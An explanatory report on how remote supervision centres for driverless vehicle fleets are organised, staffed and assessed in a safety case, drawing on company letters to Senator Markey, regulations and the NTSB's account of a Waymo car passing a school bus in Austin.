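# Remote supervision centres for driverless vehicle fleets: how they are organised, described and judged in a safety case

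## What a remote supervision centre does and what a safety case is

A remote supervision centre is the place, or set of places, from which people support driverless vehicles on the road. The term also covers the staff, their tools and their procedures, and many companies and regulators say "remote operations centre" instead. At the lorry developer Aurora, for example, staff in Coppell, Texas, and in Pittsburgh advise lorries whose software requests help, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a reply to questions from the US senator Edward Markey. In 2025 Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick told an industry conference that no driverless service ran without some form of remote oversight, Future Transport News reported.

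A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free from unreasonable risk in a stated use. Regulators increasingly want one before they let a driverless fleet onto public roads, and they want the company to account for its remote supervision centre, either in the safety case or alongside it. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has listed "Safety Case" and "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" as possible chapters of new guidance (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

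### One request, from the cones to the answer

*Fleet response* (2024), in which the American robotaxi company Waymo describes its remote staff to the public, gives an undramatic example. A driverless taxi approaches roadworks where the cones stand in an odd pattern, and its software cannot determine which lane they close.

Up to this point the automated driving system (ADS) has done all the driving. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole dynamic driving task on a sustained basis. This task is the real-time work of steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to what is on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's 2026 regulations on autonomous vehicles, excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations and waypoints from it. So passing the cones on the left is part of the dynamic driving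 task, but choosing the airport as the destination is not.

The taxi sends the centre a question about which lane the cones close. Waymo's system passes it to an available assistant who is certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what its sensors have detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. Often a one-word answer is enough. In harder cases the assistant can tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for the ADS to evaluate.

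The ADS performs the driving task throughout. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote in his letter to Markey that the average wait for an answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the ADS resolves most of its queries before a person replies. The ADS can also reject advice or delay acting on it. McNamara points to a video in which a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it.

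The taxi then drives past the cones or stops. If it stops, it may set off again by itself later. Otherwise, a roadside crew has to fetch it.

Whether the taxi should have tried to pass depends on its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and times for which its makers designed the ADS. If the roadworks put the taxi outside that domain, or if something important breaks, the ADS has to reach a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Some risk remains, because somebody may still drive into the back of a taxi stopped in a busy lane, so the centre has to consider where its vehicles stop as well as whether they do.

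### Monitoring, assistance and driving

The assistant in this story never drove the car. A good deal of law and engineering hangs on that, so the terms need care.

Remote monitoring means watching the status of vehicles from a distance without advising or driving them. Remote assistance means giving a vehicle information, advice or a new goal while its ADS keeps driving. Remote driving means performing part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time from outside the vehicle. Somebody who notices on a screen that the taxi has stopped at the cones is monitoring, somebody who tells it which lane is closed is assisting, and somebody who steers it through the gap is driving.

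Below, the words always have these meanings, which for assistance and driving stay close to California's. Elsewhere the usage is a mess. Researchers at the British transport laboratory TRL reviewed the literature and held 17 interviews with developers, regulators, insurers and others, and Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, concluded that companies applied the terms inconsistently. Five years on, a reader who compares documents will still run into trouble in at least these places:

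- Stopping a vehicle from the centre. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues put a remote emergency stop under "remote control", the same heading as remote driving. In California a remote *assistant* may alert the ADS that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition.
- Direct control under another name. Tesla calls its staff remote assistance operators, yet the company's letter to Markey describes a last resort in which they take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph. By California's definition that is remote driving.
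- The word "remote" itself. Both the TRL definition and California's can cover a person who sits inside the vehicle but out of the driver's seat.
- Monitoring. For Khastgir and Kim it is continuous observation; for Kalaiyarasan and colleagues it may be intermittent.

Khastgir said in 2025 that work was about to begin on an international standard to classify these activities. Until everybody uses such a standard, a reviewer can learn very little from the job title. It is safer to determine, for each of the centre's functions, who or what performs the dynamic driving task while that function is in use.

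### The rest of the centre's work

Besides answering vehicles, the centre usually does several other jobs. Staff talk to passengers, answer their questions and, if necessary, guide them through an evacuation. They dispatch vehicles and manage the fleet much as a conventional taxi or haulage office would, except that the instructions go to a computer. They also deal with police, fire and ambulance services. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes how an assistant in Michigan called 911 after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it stayed until police came. Staff also send crews to recover or tow vehicles that cannot go on.

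California's regulations group assistance, driving, customer support and dispatching as "remote operations support". This is sensible because one incident can require most of them within a few minutes.

### Why the centre became a safety question

If a test car has a trained driver behind the wheel, it hardly matters whether anyone in a remote office answers a call. When the car comes to traffic cones, for example, the driver can see them, take over and steer around them. Without a driver in the car, somebody or something else has to do everything the driver did.

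The TRL study set out to trace where those duties could go. It formed part of Project Endeavour, a British programme to speed up automated vehicle services, and at the time two people rode in each test vehicle. The safety driver watched the road and could take control. The test assistant watched the system's data on a screen and told the driver about anything odd. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues drew up a list of both people's duties from national trial guidelines, job advertisements and interviews, and then asked which of them a remote person could perform. They divided the remote role in two: assistance, and "remote control", by which they meant continual oversight with the power to intervene. Some of their answers:

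| Duty | Safety driver | Test assistant | Remote assistance | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take full control when people are in danger | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Watch the vehicle at all times | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Use an emergency stop | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Check the system's performance through software | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Look after passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
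| Carry out repairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Most American companies now say they provide the service in the remote assistance column. Remote assistants do not watch the vehicle all the time or take control in danger. If a company offers only assistance, the ADS has to perform those duties, and the company has to show that the ADS can perform them. Neither remote role covers repairs, which is one reason a centre needs crews on the road.

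These were untested proposals from a consultation. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues knew of no British trial on public roads that had run without a safety driver in the vehicle. The government's code of practice allowed such a trial if the organisers could show that a remote operator had the same level of oversight as a driver in the seat, but the researchers found no explanation in the code of how to show this.

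Commercial fleets have since taken a different approach. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one person for every 43 vehicles. Waymo says the assistants do not continuously monitor the vehicles. One person could not give 43 vehicles the attention that a driver in each would, so the safety claim now rests on the automated driving system (ADS) rather than the remote person.

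Sources seem to disagree about whether driverless vehicles need the centre to be safe. Khastgir and Kim told their audience that there is no safe autonomous driving without remote operations, while Interiano writes that Aurora's system operates safely without its remote staff. I suspect they are talking about different lengths of time. If nobody at the centre answers, a lorry can deal with the immediate risk by pulling off the motorway. If nobody answers all afternoon, the operator has lorries standing at the roadside and perhaps passengers waiting in its other vehicles, which creates new risks that the ADS cannot resolve alone.

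The centre also matters because it can give a car wrong information, as has already happened. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody in it stopped facing a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the centre a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

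Even so, the order of events suggests that a centre can do harm even if it cannot steer the vehicles. The ADS had correctly stopped, but it moved after a person gave it a wrong answer, and its ability to reject advice made no difference. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues had rated remote help around an obstruction as an amber risk before any safeguards. Their reasons included poor connectivity and an operator unable to respond, but not an operator who responds promptly and wrongly.

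### Claim, argument and evidence

In a safety case, a company sets out its reasons for thinking that such risks are under control. It has three parts. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is the test results, records and analyses that bear on the claim. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and people leave it out most often because they assume that enough test reports make it unnecessary.

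Interiano describes one of Aurora's safety requirements: if a remote specialist does not respond to a truck's request, for whatever reason, the truck's safety should not be affected. As a fragment of a safety case it might look like this (the evidence line is invented):

- **Claim:** a truck stays safe if nobody in the centre answers its request.
- **Argument:** the ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task with or without an answer, and if none comes it pulls off the road and stops, so no hazard depends on a prompt reply.
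- **Evidence:** track and simulator runs on every type of road in the operational design domain in which testers withheld the answer, and logs of every unanswered request in service.

A reviewer can attack any of the three lines. The tests may all have taken place on roads with a wide shoulder, while some of the real routes have none. A stopped truck may itself be a hazard, which would leave a gap in the argument. The claim may also be true but too narrow. It covers silence but not a wrong answer, so the Austin incident would not contradict it. The company would need a second claim, that a mistaken answer does not lead the ADS into a dangerous or unlawful manoeuvre, and the Austin incident is evidence against that claim.

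A complete case has many such claims under a single one at the top. In California's wording, the top claim is that the ADS does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* summarises the draft UN rules as also requiring claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Neither text requires zero risk. The British code for trials referred to reducing risk to a tolerable level and, like the other two, left open how much risk is too much and who decides.

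Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021), British guidance for people who review safety cases, distinguishes an operational safety case (how people run the trial), a system safety case (how the vehicle behaves) and a security case (how the company keeps attackers out). It covers only research trials, not commercial service, but the division is still useful because a remote centre involves all three. The assistants' training is an operational matter, the ADS's response when it receives no reply from the centre is a system matter, and protecting the link between them from attack is a security matter. Zenzic asks for a fuller case when the vehicle has no conventional safety driver, and prescribes no single format.

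### Three documents that are easily confused with it

A system description covers what the system consists of, what each part does and how the parts interact. For example, it may state that a request goes to the first free assistant who holds the right certificate. That statement can be accurate even if the arrangement is inadequate. The safety case needs the description because nobody can judge an argument about a centre they cannot picture, but the description does not include the claim that the centre is good enough.

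A safety management system is the organisation's set of policies and processes for finding, controlling and reviewing safety risks. If a remote assistant gives a wrong answer, for example, the system determines who investigates, who changes the training and who checks that the change worked. UN News (2026) reports that the new UN regulations require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems for the whole life of an ADS. In California, the safety case submission includes both the description of the system and the account of safety management, although the three serve different purposes.

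A certificate of compliance records that an assessor found that something met a stated set of requirements. McNamara reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme in 2025, including a visit of several days to a centre, and confirmed that it followed an industry best practice. The wrong answer in Austin came in January 2026. An audit of training and procedures cannot guarantee that every answer will be right, so one mistake does not mean the audit was careless. But the mistake shows why a certificate cannot replace the argument in a safety case. Somebody still has to explain why a centre that meets the requirements is safe enough for this fleet on these roads.

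### Who writes the case and who judges it

The manufacturer is answerable for the ADS, and the operator runs the fleet. Waymo does both, but the two can be different companies. California's regulations provide for a manufacturer that supplies an ADS as a service to a vehicle owner or lessee.

A vehicle approval authority decides whether a vehicle with its ADS is fit for the road, and an operator licensing authority decides whether a company is fit to run a service with it. Countries divide this work differently, and one office may do much of both jobs.

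The manufacturer must prove how the ADS handles a wrong answer from an assistant at the centre, but how often assistants give wrong answers depends on whoever hires, trains and supervises them, which may be the operator or a contractor. If these are separate companies, the manufacturer's argument about the vehicle relies partly on another firm's records of staff performance, and the manufacturer needs some way to find out when that performance gets worse.

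## Deciding which decisions remote staff may take

A company has to settle what its remote staff may do before it can work out how many people it needs or what to teach them. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) suggests that companies tend to choose between the two based on how much effort each system takes to integrate. It recommends starting instead from the situations inside the operational design domain that the ADS cannot handle alone. Remote staff might need to provide a way round a van parked across the lane, or just a one-word answer about a traffic light half hidden by a tree. If the driving software itself has crashed, advice is useless because nothing on board can act on it, and the company needs remote driving or a roadside crew.

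Remote staff can be given seven powers, ordered here from least to most control over the vehicle's movement: watching, answering questions, proposing paths, approving manoeuvres, setting goals, ordering a stop and driving. Ranking them by danger would give a different order. In Austin, a one-word answer sent a car past children boarding a bus, although answering questions is the second weakest power.

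### Watching and answering

Staff who only watch a vehicle have no authority over it and cannot misdirect it, but it is a problem if the company relies on them to notice hazards without acknowledging it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors its fleet, but its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, told Senator Markey that staff are not "in the loop" until a vehicle sends a request. Under that design, nobody in the centre has to spot a car drifting towards a cyclist, and the safety case must show that controlling a hazard never depends on staff spotting it.

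If the company relies on remote staff to notice problems, their job is different. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, calls a person a supervisor if they must notice a problem and step in, and a decider if they wait for the system's request. The British standards body BSI (2023) goes further and defines a person who monitors the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as driving remotely, even if they never touch a control. A company that counts watching as a safeguard therefore needs evidence about attention, such as how quickly staff near the end of a shift notice a staged fault.

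Remote staff most often help by answering questions, which vary greatly in seriousness. McNamara writes that some questions at Waymo concern only whether a car is occupied or clean. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman lists more serious ones: what a hand signal from somebody directing traffic means, whether an object is a person or an optical effect, and whether a car may move after a crash that might have involved a pedestrian.

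The ADS makes the final decision on how the vehicle acts on a remote assistant's answer. A late answer only delays the vehicle, provided it is waiting somewhere safe. The effect of a wrong answer depends on whether the ADS can detect the mistake. If an assistant reports a clear lane but the sensors detect a bollard in it, the car can stop. If an assistant wrongly reports that flashing lights are off, there may be no solid object for the sensors to detect. The safety case therefore has to assess each type of question separately, because a general argument about "assistance" cannot cover both cases.

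### Paths, approvals and new goals

The ADS can check a proposed path before following it. In a letter for Motional, another robotaxi developer, Samuel Wempe gives the example of an agent who suggests two successive lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. He writes that the ADS checks the surroundings when it is about to carry out the manoeuvre and stays put if it finds an object in the way. McNamara reports that Waymo tests every software release to check that its ADS rejects unsafe paths.

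Checking a suggested path against the vehicle's sensor data works well when the suggestion arrives late, because the sensors can detect that a gap has closed. The check is less reliable when a path is physically clear but wrong, such as one that crosses a fire hose or enters a street that police have just closed. Tests for the safety case therefore need to include some bad paths with no obstacle in them.

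With an approval, the vehicle proposes a plan and the person consents. This can be the stronger power, because the person may be lifting a restriction that engineers imposed for a reason. Nicole DuPuis of May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, writes that its agents can approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes a typical case in which temporary lane markings lead onto the hard shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive, and the ADS requests confirmation before following them.

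If an approval comes late, the vehicle waits, but a wrong approval is more worrying. An assistant who has approved two hundred sound plans may well approve the next out of habit, without checking it carefully. The company can measure this in training by mixing bad plans with real ones and counting how many bad plans the assistant approves. It should also show that the ADS keeps checking for collisions after a person has relaxed one of its other rules.

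When remote staff set a new goal for a vehicle, such as a different destination, the ADS has to find a safe way there or refuse. One goal can also apply to a whole fleet. Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, a study for the American research organisation MITRE, describe centres that draw "avoidance areas" on the map for vehicles to keep out of. If staff are late drawing an area around a fire, cars keep arriving there. If they draw it in the wrong place, they may divert hundreds of cars into streets that cannot take them. Rudin and colleagues propose recording how long an area takes to come into force and how often vehicles enter it anyway. Having a second person check fleet-wide changes before they take effect also seems worth the effort.

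### Ordering a stop, and driving

A remote stop can be dangerous, because the vehicle may come to rest on a level crossing or in the fast lane. Motional's agents may direct a car to stop at an emergency scene, but the ADS finds the place and carries out the manoeuvre. This division makes sense, but the company then has to prove that the ADS can find an acceptable place from anywhere on its routes. If the company also claims that a person will stop a vehicle in time to prevent a crash, it has made that person a supervisor and must prove that they can do it.

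In remote driving, the remote operator takes over final authority. Tesla allows this as a last resort, to move a car from a "compromising position" without waiting for a crew, according to the company's letter, signed by Karen Steakley. The automated driving system (ADS) must grant the operator access, the car caps the speed at 10 mph, and the system first checks connection quality and vehicle health. An assessor would still need to ask which entry condition applies, since the letter gives it once as 2 mph or less and once as stationary, and what happens if the ADS has failed and cannot grant access.

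Delay matters most when deciding which decisions remote staff may take. At 10 mph a car covers about four and a half metres every second, and the remote driver is watching slightly delayed video. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who used to sit with military drone crews to study their work, sees robotaxi companies repeating the US military's early mistakes with drones, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026). One of these is delayed communication, because the cars depend on mobile networks that are sometimes patchy.

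Waymo rejects remote driving but has built something close to it. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent could prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. McNamara says that nobody has used the tool outside training. He describes it as assistance, but once a person has set the speed and steering, the ADS has little left to do except stop the car. The safety case has to establish who checks for a person standing on the shoulder, whatever the company calls the tool.

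The seven letters to Markey, taken together, give this picture of company practice:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora (lorries) | Give information or advice when a lorry requests it | None |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve those the vehicle proposes | None |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another; direct it to move or stop | None |
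| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | None |
| Tesla | Advise; change the path or destination; nudge the car a short way forwards or back; reboot systems | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Answer questions; suggest paths | None in service; the 2 mph tool exists |
| Zoox | Assess the scene; suggest a path | None |

Aurora's position is the most restrictive. Interiano writes that the company designed its lorries so that nobody, whether employee or intruder, can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. Human Progress reports that the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai disclosed in early 2025 that each remote operator covered 20 vehicles, but this ratio doesn't show whether the operator advises or drives. McNamara implies that some Chinese companies drive remotely, but he speaks for a competitor, so an assessor would want confirmation from the companies themselves.

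### The school buses in Austin

Waymo's problems with school buses began before any remote assistant was involved. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta. Waymo changed its software and told the regulator that every affected car had the fix by 17 November. It filed a recall in December.

The incidents in Austin continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district had documented 23 by late January. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons, when the buses run. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

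The car that received the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street on 12 January should already have had the new software. In the NTSB's account, it was 7:55 on a clear, dry morning. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central divider. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane, and the Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three westbound cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent its question, and a fourth car went past before the assistant's "No" arrived. When the Waymo car set off, the car behind it followed.

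Part of the problem may be that "is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. "No" is the right reply if the vehicle is not a school bus, and also if it is a school bus with its lights off, so the reply alone doesn't show which of these the assistant believed. The wrong "No" sent an empty car past children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. A centre could allow for this difference by accepting one person's "Yes" but requiring a second person to confirm a "No". Alternatively, the ADS could keep the car stopped for as long as its cameras detect the bus's stop arms.

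*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the company letters, raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the assistant an outdated picture. This seems unlikely, because four vehicles passed the bus after the car stopped and before the assistant answered, and Waymo says its normal delay is a fraction of a second.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's overall record to CBS News, saying that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, that none of these events involved a collision, and that he was confident the cars do better around buses than human drivers. Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, but each driver's mistake involved only one car, whereas every car in the fleet can send remote staff the same badly framed question.

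The matter is still open. The NTSB, which expected to need 12 to 14 months, has also looked into a pass on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began a review, covering 2,895 cars, of whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the November 2025 fix, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

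The NTSB's preliminary report describes a remote assistant's answer only for the pass on 12 January. It matters how many of the other passes began with a person's mistake and how many with the software's, because the two need different remedies. Better bus detection, for example, would not stop an assistant from wrongly telling the car to go.

### Whether advice is a safety function

Most of the companies say that assistance is not driving, and several rely on a document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of developers that works under the engineering society SAE. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) separates assistance from remote driving and describes assistance in three steps: the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts a request, and the assistant responds. The document lists examples of triggers and of the data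 an assistant might need. It also makes suggestions on training, which the consortium addressed again in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026).

Koopman quotes the disputed statement that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions like the DDT" (dynamic driving task). "Cannot" could mean that designers should never give an assistant a task on which safety depends, which is an excellent rule. It could also mean that assistants never do such tasks, but the Austin case contradicts this. An assistant there decided whether a bus had its signals on, which is part of watching the road and responding to it, and therefore part of the dynamic driving task.

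Koopman's view has changed since the document was new, when he told AutoVision News that it was useful and timely, and that the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he now strongly disagrees with any conclusion from it that assistants have no part in safety. He argues that an ADS confident enough to act would not need to request help. The request would be pointless unless the answer could change what the vehicle does, so whoever gives the answer has a duty to take care.

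In reply, McNamara writes that Waymo's ADS sends requests even when it could confidently proceed, and that the requests are not designed to help avoid collisions. James Owens of Nuro, which develops driverless technology for other companies' vehicles, writes that its system overrides any input that could create a risk. Nalevanko says that a Zoox car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

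These are good answers where the risk is hitting something. They are much weaker where the assistant's answer is the best information the car has, as with a signal the ADS could not read. Koopman recounts that in January 2024 a remote operator's wrong command took a Waymo car through a red light, and a moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently while reacting to the car. No injuries were reported. The right to reject advice did not prevent that incident either.

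Koopman's other example is a hypothetical variation on a real crash. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian, alerted its supervision centre and pulled over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath. Suppose the car had waited, and a remote assistant had missed the signs that someone was under it and told it to pull over. Few people would call the assistant blameless, even though the assistant had only given advice.

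Part of the dispute is over what "responsible" means. The companies use it to mean that the ADS performs the driving task, while Koopman means legal responsibility, which a computer cannot bear. Yoshida, in *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, reports a legal view that courts would traditionally treat an employee who drives remotely as a human driver, but that laws naming the ADS as the driver leave the status of remote assistance unclear. Koopman would prefer to hold the manufacturer liable for accepting bad advice, and warns against a system in which the assistant exists mainly to take the blame. Koopman's position is closer to the companies' account of their own engineering than the tone of either side suggests.

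Rudin and colleagues offer the most usable rule for a safety case, which is to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. The rule requires the company to produce that evidence, but it doesn't require anyone to call assistants drivers.

### Whether to publish how often vehicles need help

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of those sessions altered the vehicle's driving plan. All seven declined to give the figures. His office argues that the public cannot judge how autonomous the cars are without these figures, and it announced plans for a law that would include reporting requirements (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

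Several companies cite commercial secrecy for withholding their figures. McNamara argues that rivals could infer Waymo's engineering progress from them, and that the raw count is immaterial because the ADS resolves most requests by itself. DuPuis objects that companies do not count sessions in a standard way, so a comparison could mislead. Motional disclosed slightly more than the others. It said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but did not say how often its cars need help.

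A small remote staff does not prove that driverless cars rarely need people, though defenders sometimes argue that it does. Human Progress, for example, cites Waymo's 70 assistants for 3,000 cars as proof. But if each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people working continuously could give each car nearly three answers an hour.

DuPuis and McNamara are right that the raw rate of requests for help is a poor measure of safety. A company could halve it by raising the threshold at which its ADS requests help, and the cars might well become more dangerous. Koopman told AutoVision News that the safety problem would be a vehicle that fails to call when it should, and that frequent calls were a matter of cost. Andrew Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, likewise objects to treating human help as a "gotcha".

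But Markey also asked how often the human input altered the plan, and that question is much harder to dismiss. The figure would show the number of times a wrong answer could have mattered. Combined with the share of answers that reviewers later judged wrong, it would allow a rough estimate of how many bad instructions vehicles follow. Waymo already scores its agents on correctness, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week, so at least some of the data exist. McNamara objects to putting them in a letter that may become public without legal protection. That is no reason to withhold them from the body that judges the safety case, which cannot assess a claim about wrong answers without knowing how common they are.

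### The powers side by side

A centre that grants several of these powers needs the proof for each one separately.

| Power | Who has final authority | Worst credible error | What the safety case must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | The ADS | Staff miss a hazard that the company relied on them to notice | No hazard depends on watching, or staff notice staged faults in time |
| Answering a question | The ADS, though it may be unable to check the answer | A wrong answer sends the vehicle through a red light or past a school bus | For each type of question, the ADS or a second person catches dangerous answers, or such answers are rare enough |
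| Proposing a path | The ADS | The path is clear of obstacles but forbidden or hazardous | The ADS refuses bad paths, including those with nothing in the way |
| Approving a manoeuvre | The person lifts the restriction; the ADS carries out the manoeuvre or refuses | Out of habit, staff approve a plan that leads into oncoming traffic | Staff catch planted bad plans, and collision checks stay on |
| Setting a new goal | The person chooses the goal; the ADS chooses how to reach it, or refuses | One wrong entry diverts a whole fleet into unsuitable streets | The ADS refuses goals outside its operational design domain, and someone checks fleet-wide changes |
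| Ordering a stop | The person orders it; the ADS chooses the place | The vehicle stops on a level crossing or in a fast lane | The ADS can find an acceptable place anywhere on its routes, and no hazard depends on a prompt order |
| Driving | The person, within limits the vehicle enforces | The vehicle hits somebody whom the remote driver could not see | The view, the connection, the speed limit and both handovers are adequate, and the vehicle stops safely if the connection fails |

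## Staffing the centre for normal days and for surges

Once a company has decided which powers its remote staff will have, it needs enough qualified people to use them at all hours. A dozen people may be plenty for a thousand cars on an ordinary day. It is harder to staff for a day when all the cars need help within the same few minutes.

### Roles, and who passes what to whom

Front-line assistants answer most requests. At Waymo they wait in what McNamara calls a "work assignment pool". An assistant takes a request from any car, answers it and returns to the pool, so nobody looks after a particular set of cars. Tesla's software also assigns requests, and Steakley writes that operators cannot connect to a car at will.

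Crashes and police contact take different skills and much more time than routine questions. Waymo gives them to its Event Response Team, made up of its most senior assistants, who deal with collisions, speak to the police and the rider, gather data for reports to regulators and arrange towing. A question about cones takes seconds, but a crash could easily occupy a specialist for an hour. Having a separate team keeps crashes from delaying answers to short questions, but the team is small, and a few simultaneous crashes can occupy all its members.

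Passenger support can be a separate desk or part of the assistant's job. Tesla's operators both assist the cars and speak to riders over a two-way audio link. When operators do both jobs, one frightened passenger can keep several cars waiting for help, so the company has to count conversations with passengers as well as requests from cars when it works out how many operators it needs.

Motional keeps supervisors on site so that agents can pass difficult cases to them. At May Mobility, according to DuPuis, site managers judge before every shift whether each agent is fit to work, and later watch some agents handle live requests. A supervisor or manager also needs the authority to reduce demand. Nalevanko writes that Zoox tracks in real time how busy its staff are across its centres, and will bring in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or cut the number of robotaxis available.

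If Motional's agents cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and, as a last resort, the company may send a field crew to it.

Written rules should set out when staff escalate a case. For the taxi at the roadworks, a specialist might take over if the front-line assistant hasn't resolved the case within one minute, and the centre might send a crew if the taxi still blocks a lane after three minutes. These times are invented, and a company would have to justify its own. It would also have to consider what happens when staff escalate many cases at once, because each team above the front line is smaller than the one below.

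### Who may do the work

California updated its regulations in April 2026, and its rules for driverless testing treat remote assistants and remote drivers quite differently. California DMV sets the following conditions in sections 227.40 and 227.38:

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | None | A remote driver permit from the DMV |
| Driving licence | Valid | Valid for the vehicle type, and held for the past three years |
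| Driving record | No condition | At most one violation point; no at-fault crash causing injury or death; no drink- or drug-driving conviction or suspension in ten years |
| Certification | For each type of request | For each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific rule | The manufacturer must describe its risk assessments and how it will reduce fatigue |

Training for both jobs must cover the ADS, the tools and the escalation path. Staff complete a foundation course and then train for each type of request or task, and the manufacturer must keep a current list of who holds which certificate. The manufacturer must send the DMV a new course outline within ten business days of any material change. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also follow the same working-hour limits and drug-testing rules as lorry drivers in the cab.

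The stricter treatment of remote drivers makes sense, but the gap on fatigue is odd, because a tired assistant can misread a school bus's lights as easily as a tired driver can. The licence requirement is also a weak filter for assistants, since a licence shows that somebody once learned to drive but is little evidence of how well they interpret an unfamiliar street on a screen. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which seems more relevant to the job.

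Companies set their own standards beyond the legal minimum. Senator Markey found that operators' qualifications vary significantly, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Motional's training takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course and work supervised by an instructor. May Mobility's trainees pass written and simulated assessments before they help a real vehicle, at first away from public roads. Waymo has its trainees work through recordings of real events, tests them on each type of request, and recertifies everyone every six months.

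Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness. These can conflict, because an agent who rewinds the video to check for a stop arm takes longer. An assessor might therefore ask to see the error rate of the fastest staff. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, until the agent has retrained. That removes a risk quickly, but it gives staff a reason not to report errors nobody else has noticed. Aurora has a non-retaliation policy for people who report safety concerns or fatigue.

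Working hours also vary considerably. Interiano reports 12-hour day and night shifts at Aurora, three or four days a week. Tesla's operators typically spend seven and a half hours in the seat and work no more than five days in a row. At May Mobility, an agent takes a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's shifts typically last nine hours and overlap by an hour, which avoids a whole team leaving just as the next one logs in.

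### What 43 vehicles per person shows

Waymo is still the best-documented case. In February 2026, about 70 assistants supported its 3,000 vehicles from four sites: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in the Philippines. If one site fails, the system reassigns its work to the others.

Both numbers in the ratio need qualifying. The 70 assistants on duty include the Event Response Team, as Waymo notes, so fewer than 70 are free to answer ordinary questions. The 3,000 vehicles are the whole fleet, and nobody outside the company knows how many are on the road at a given moment, according to *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Trips are a somewhat better measure. The fleet completes 400,000 a week, which is about 2,400 an hour, or 34 an hour for each assistant on duty.

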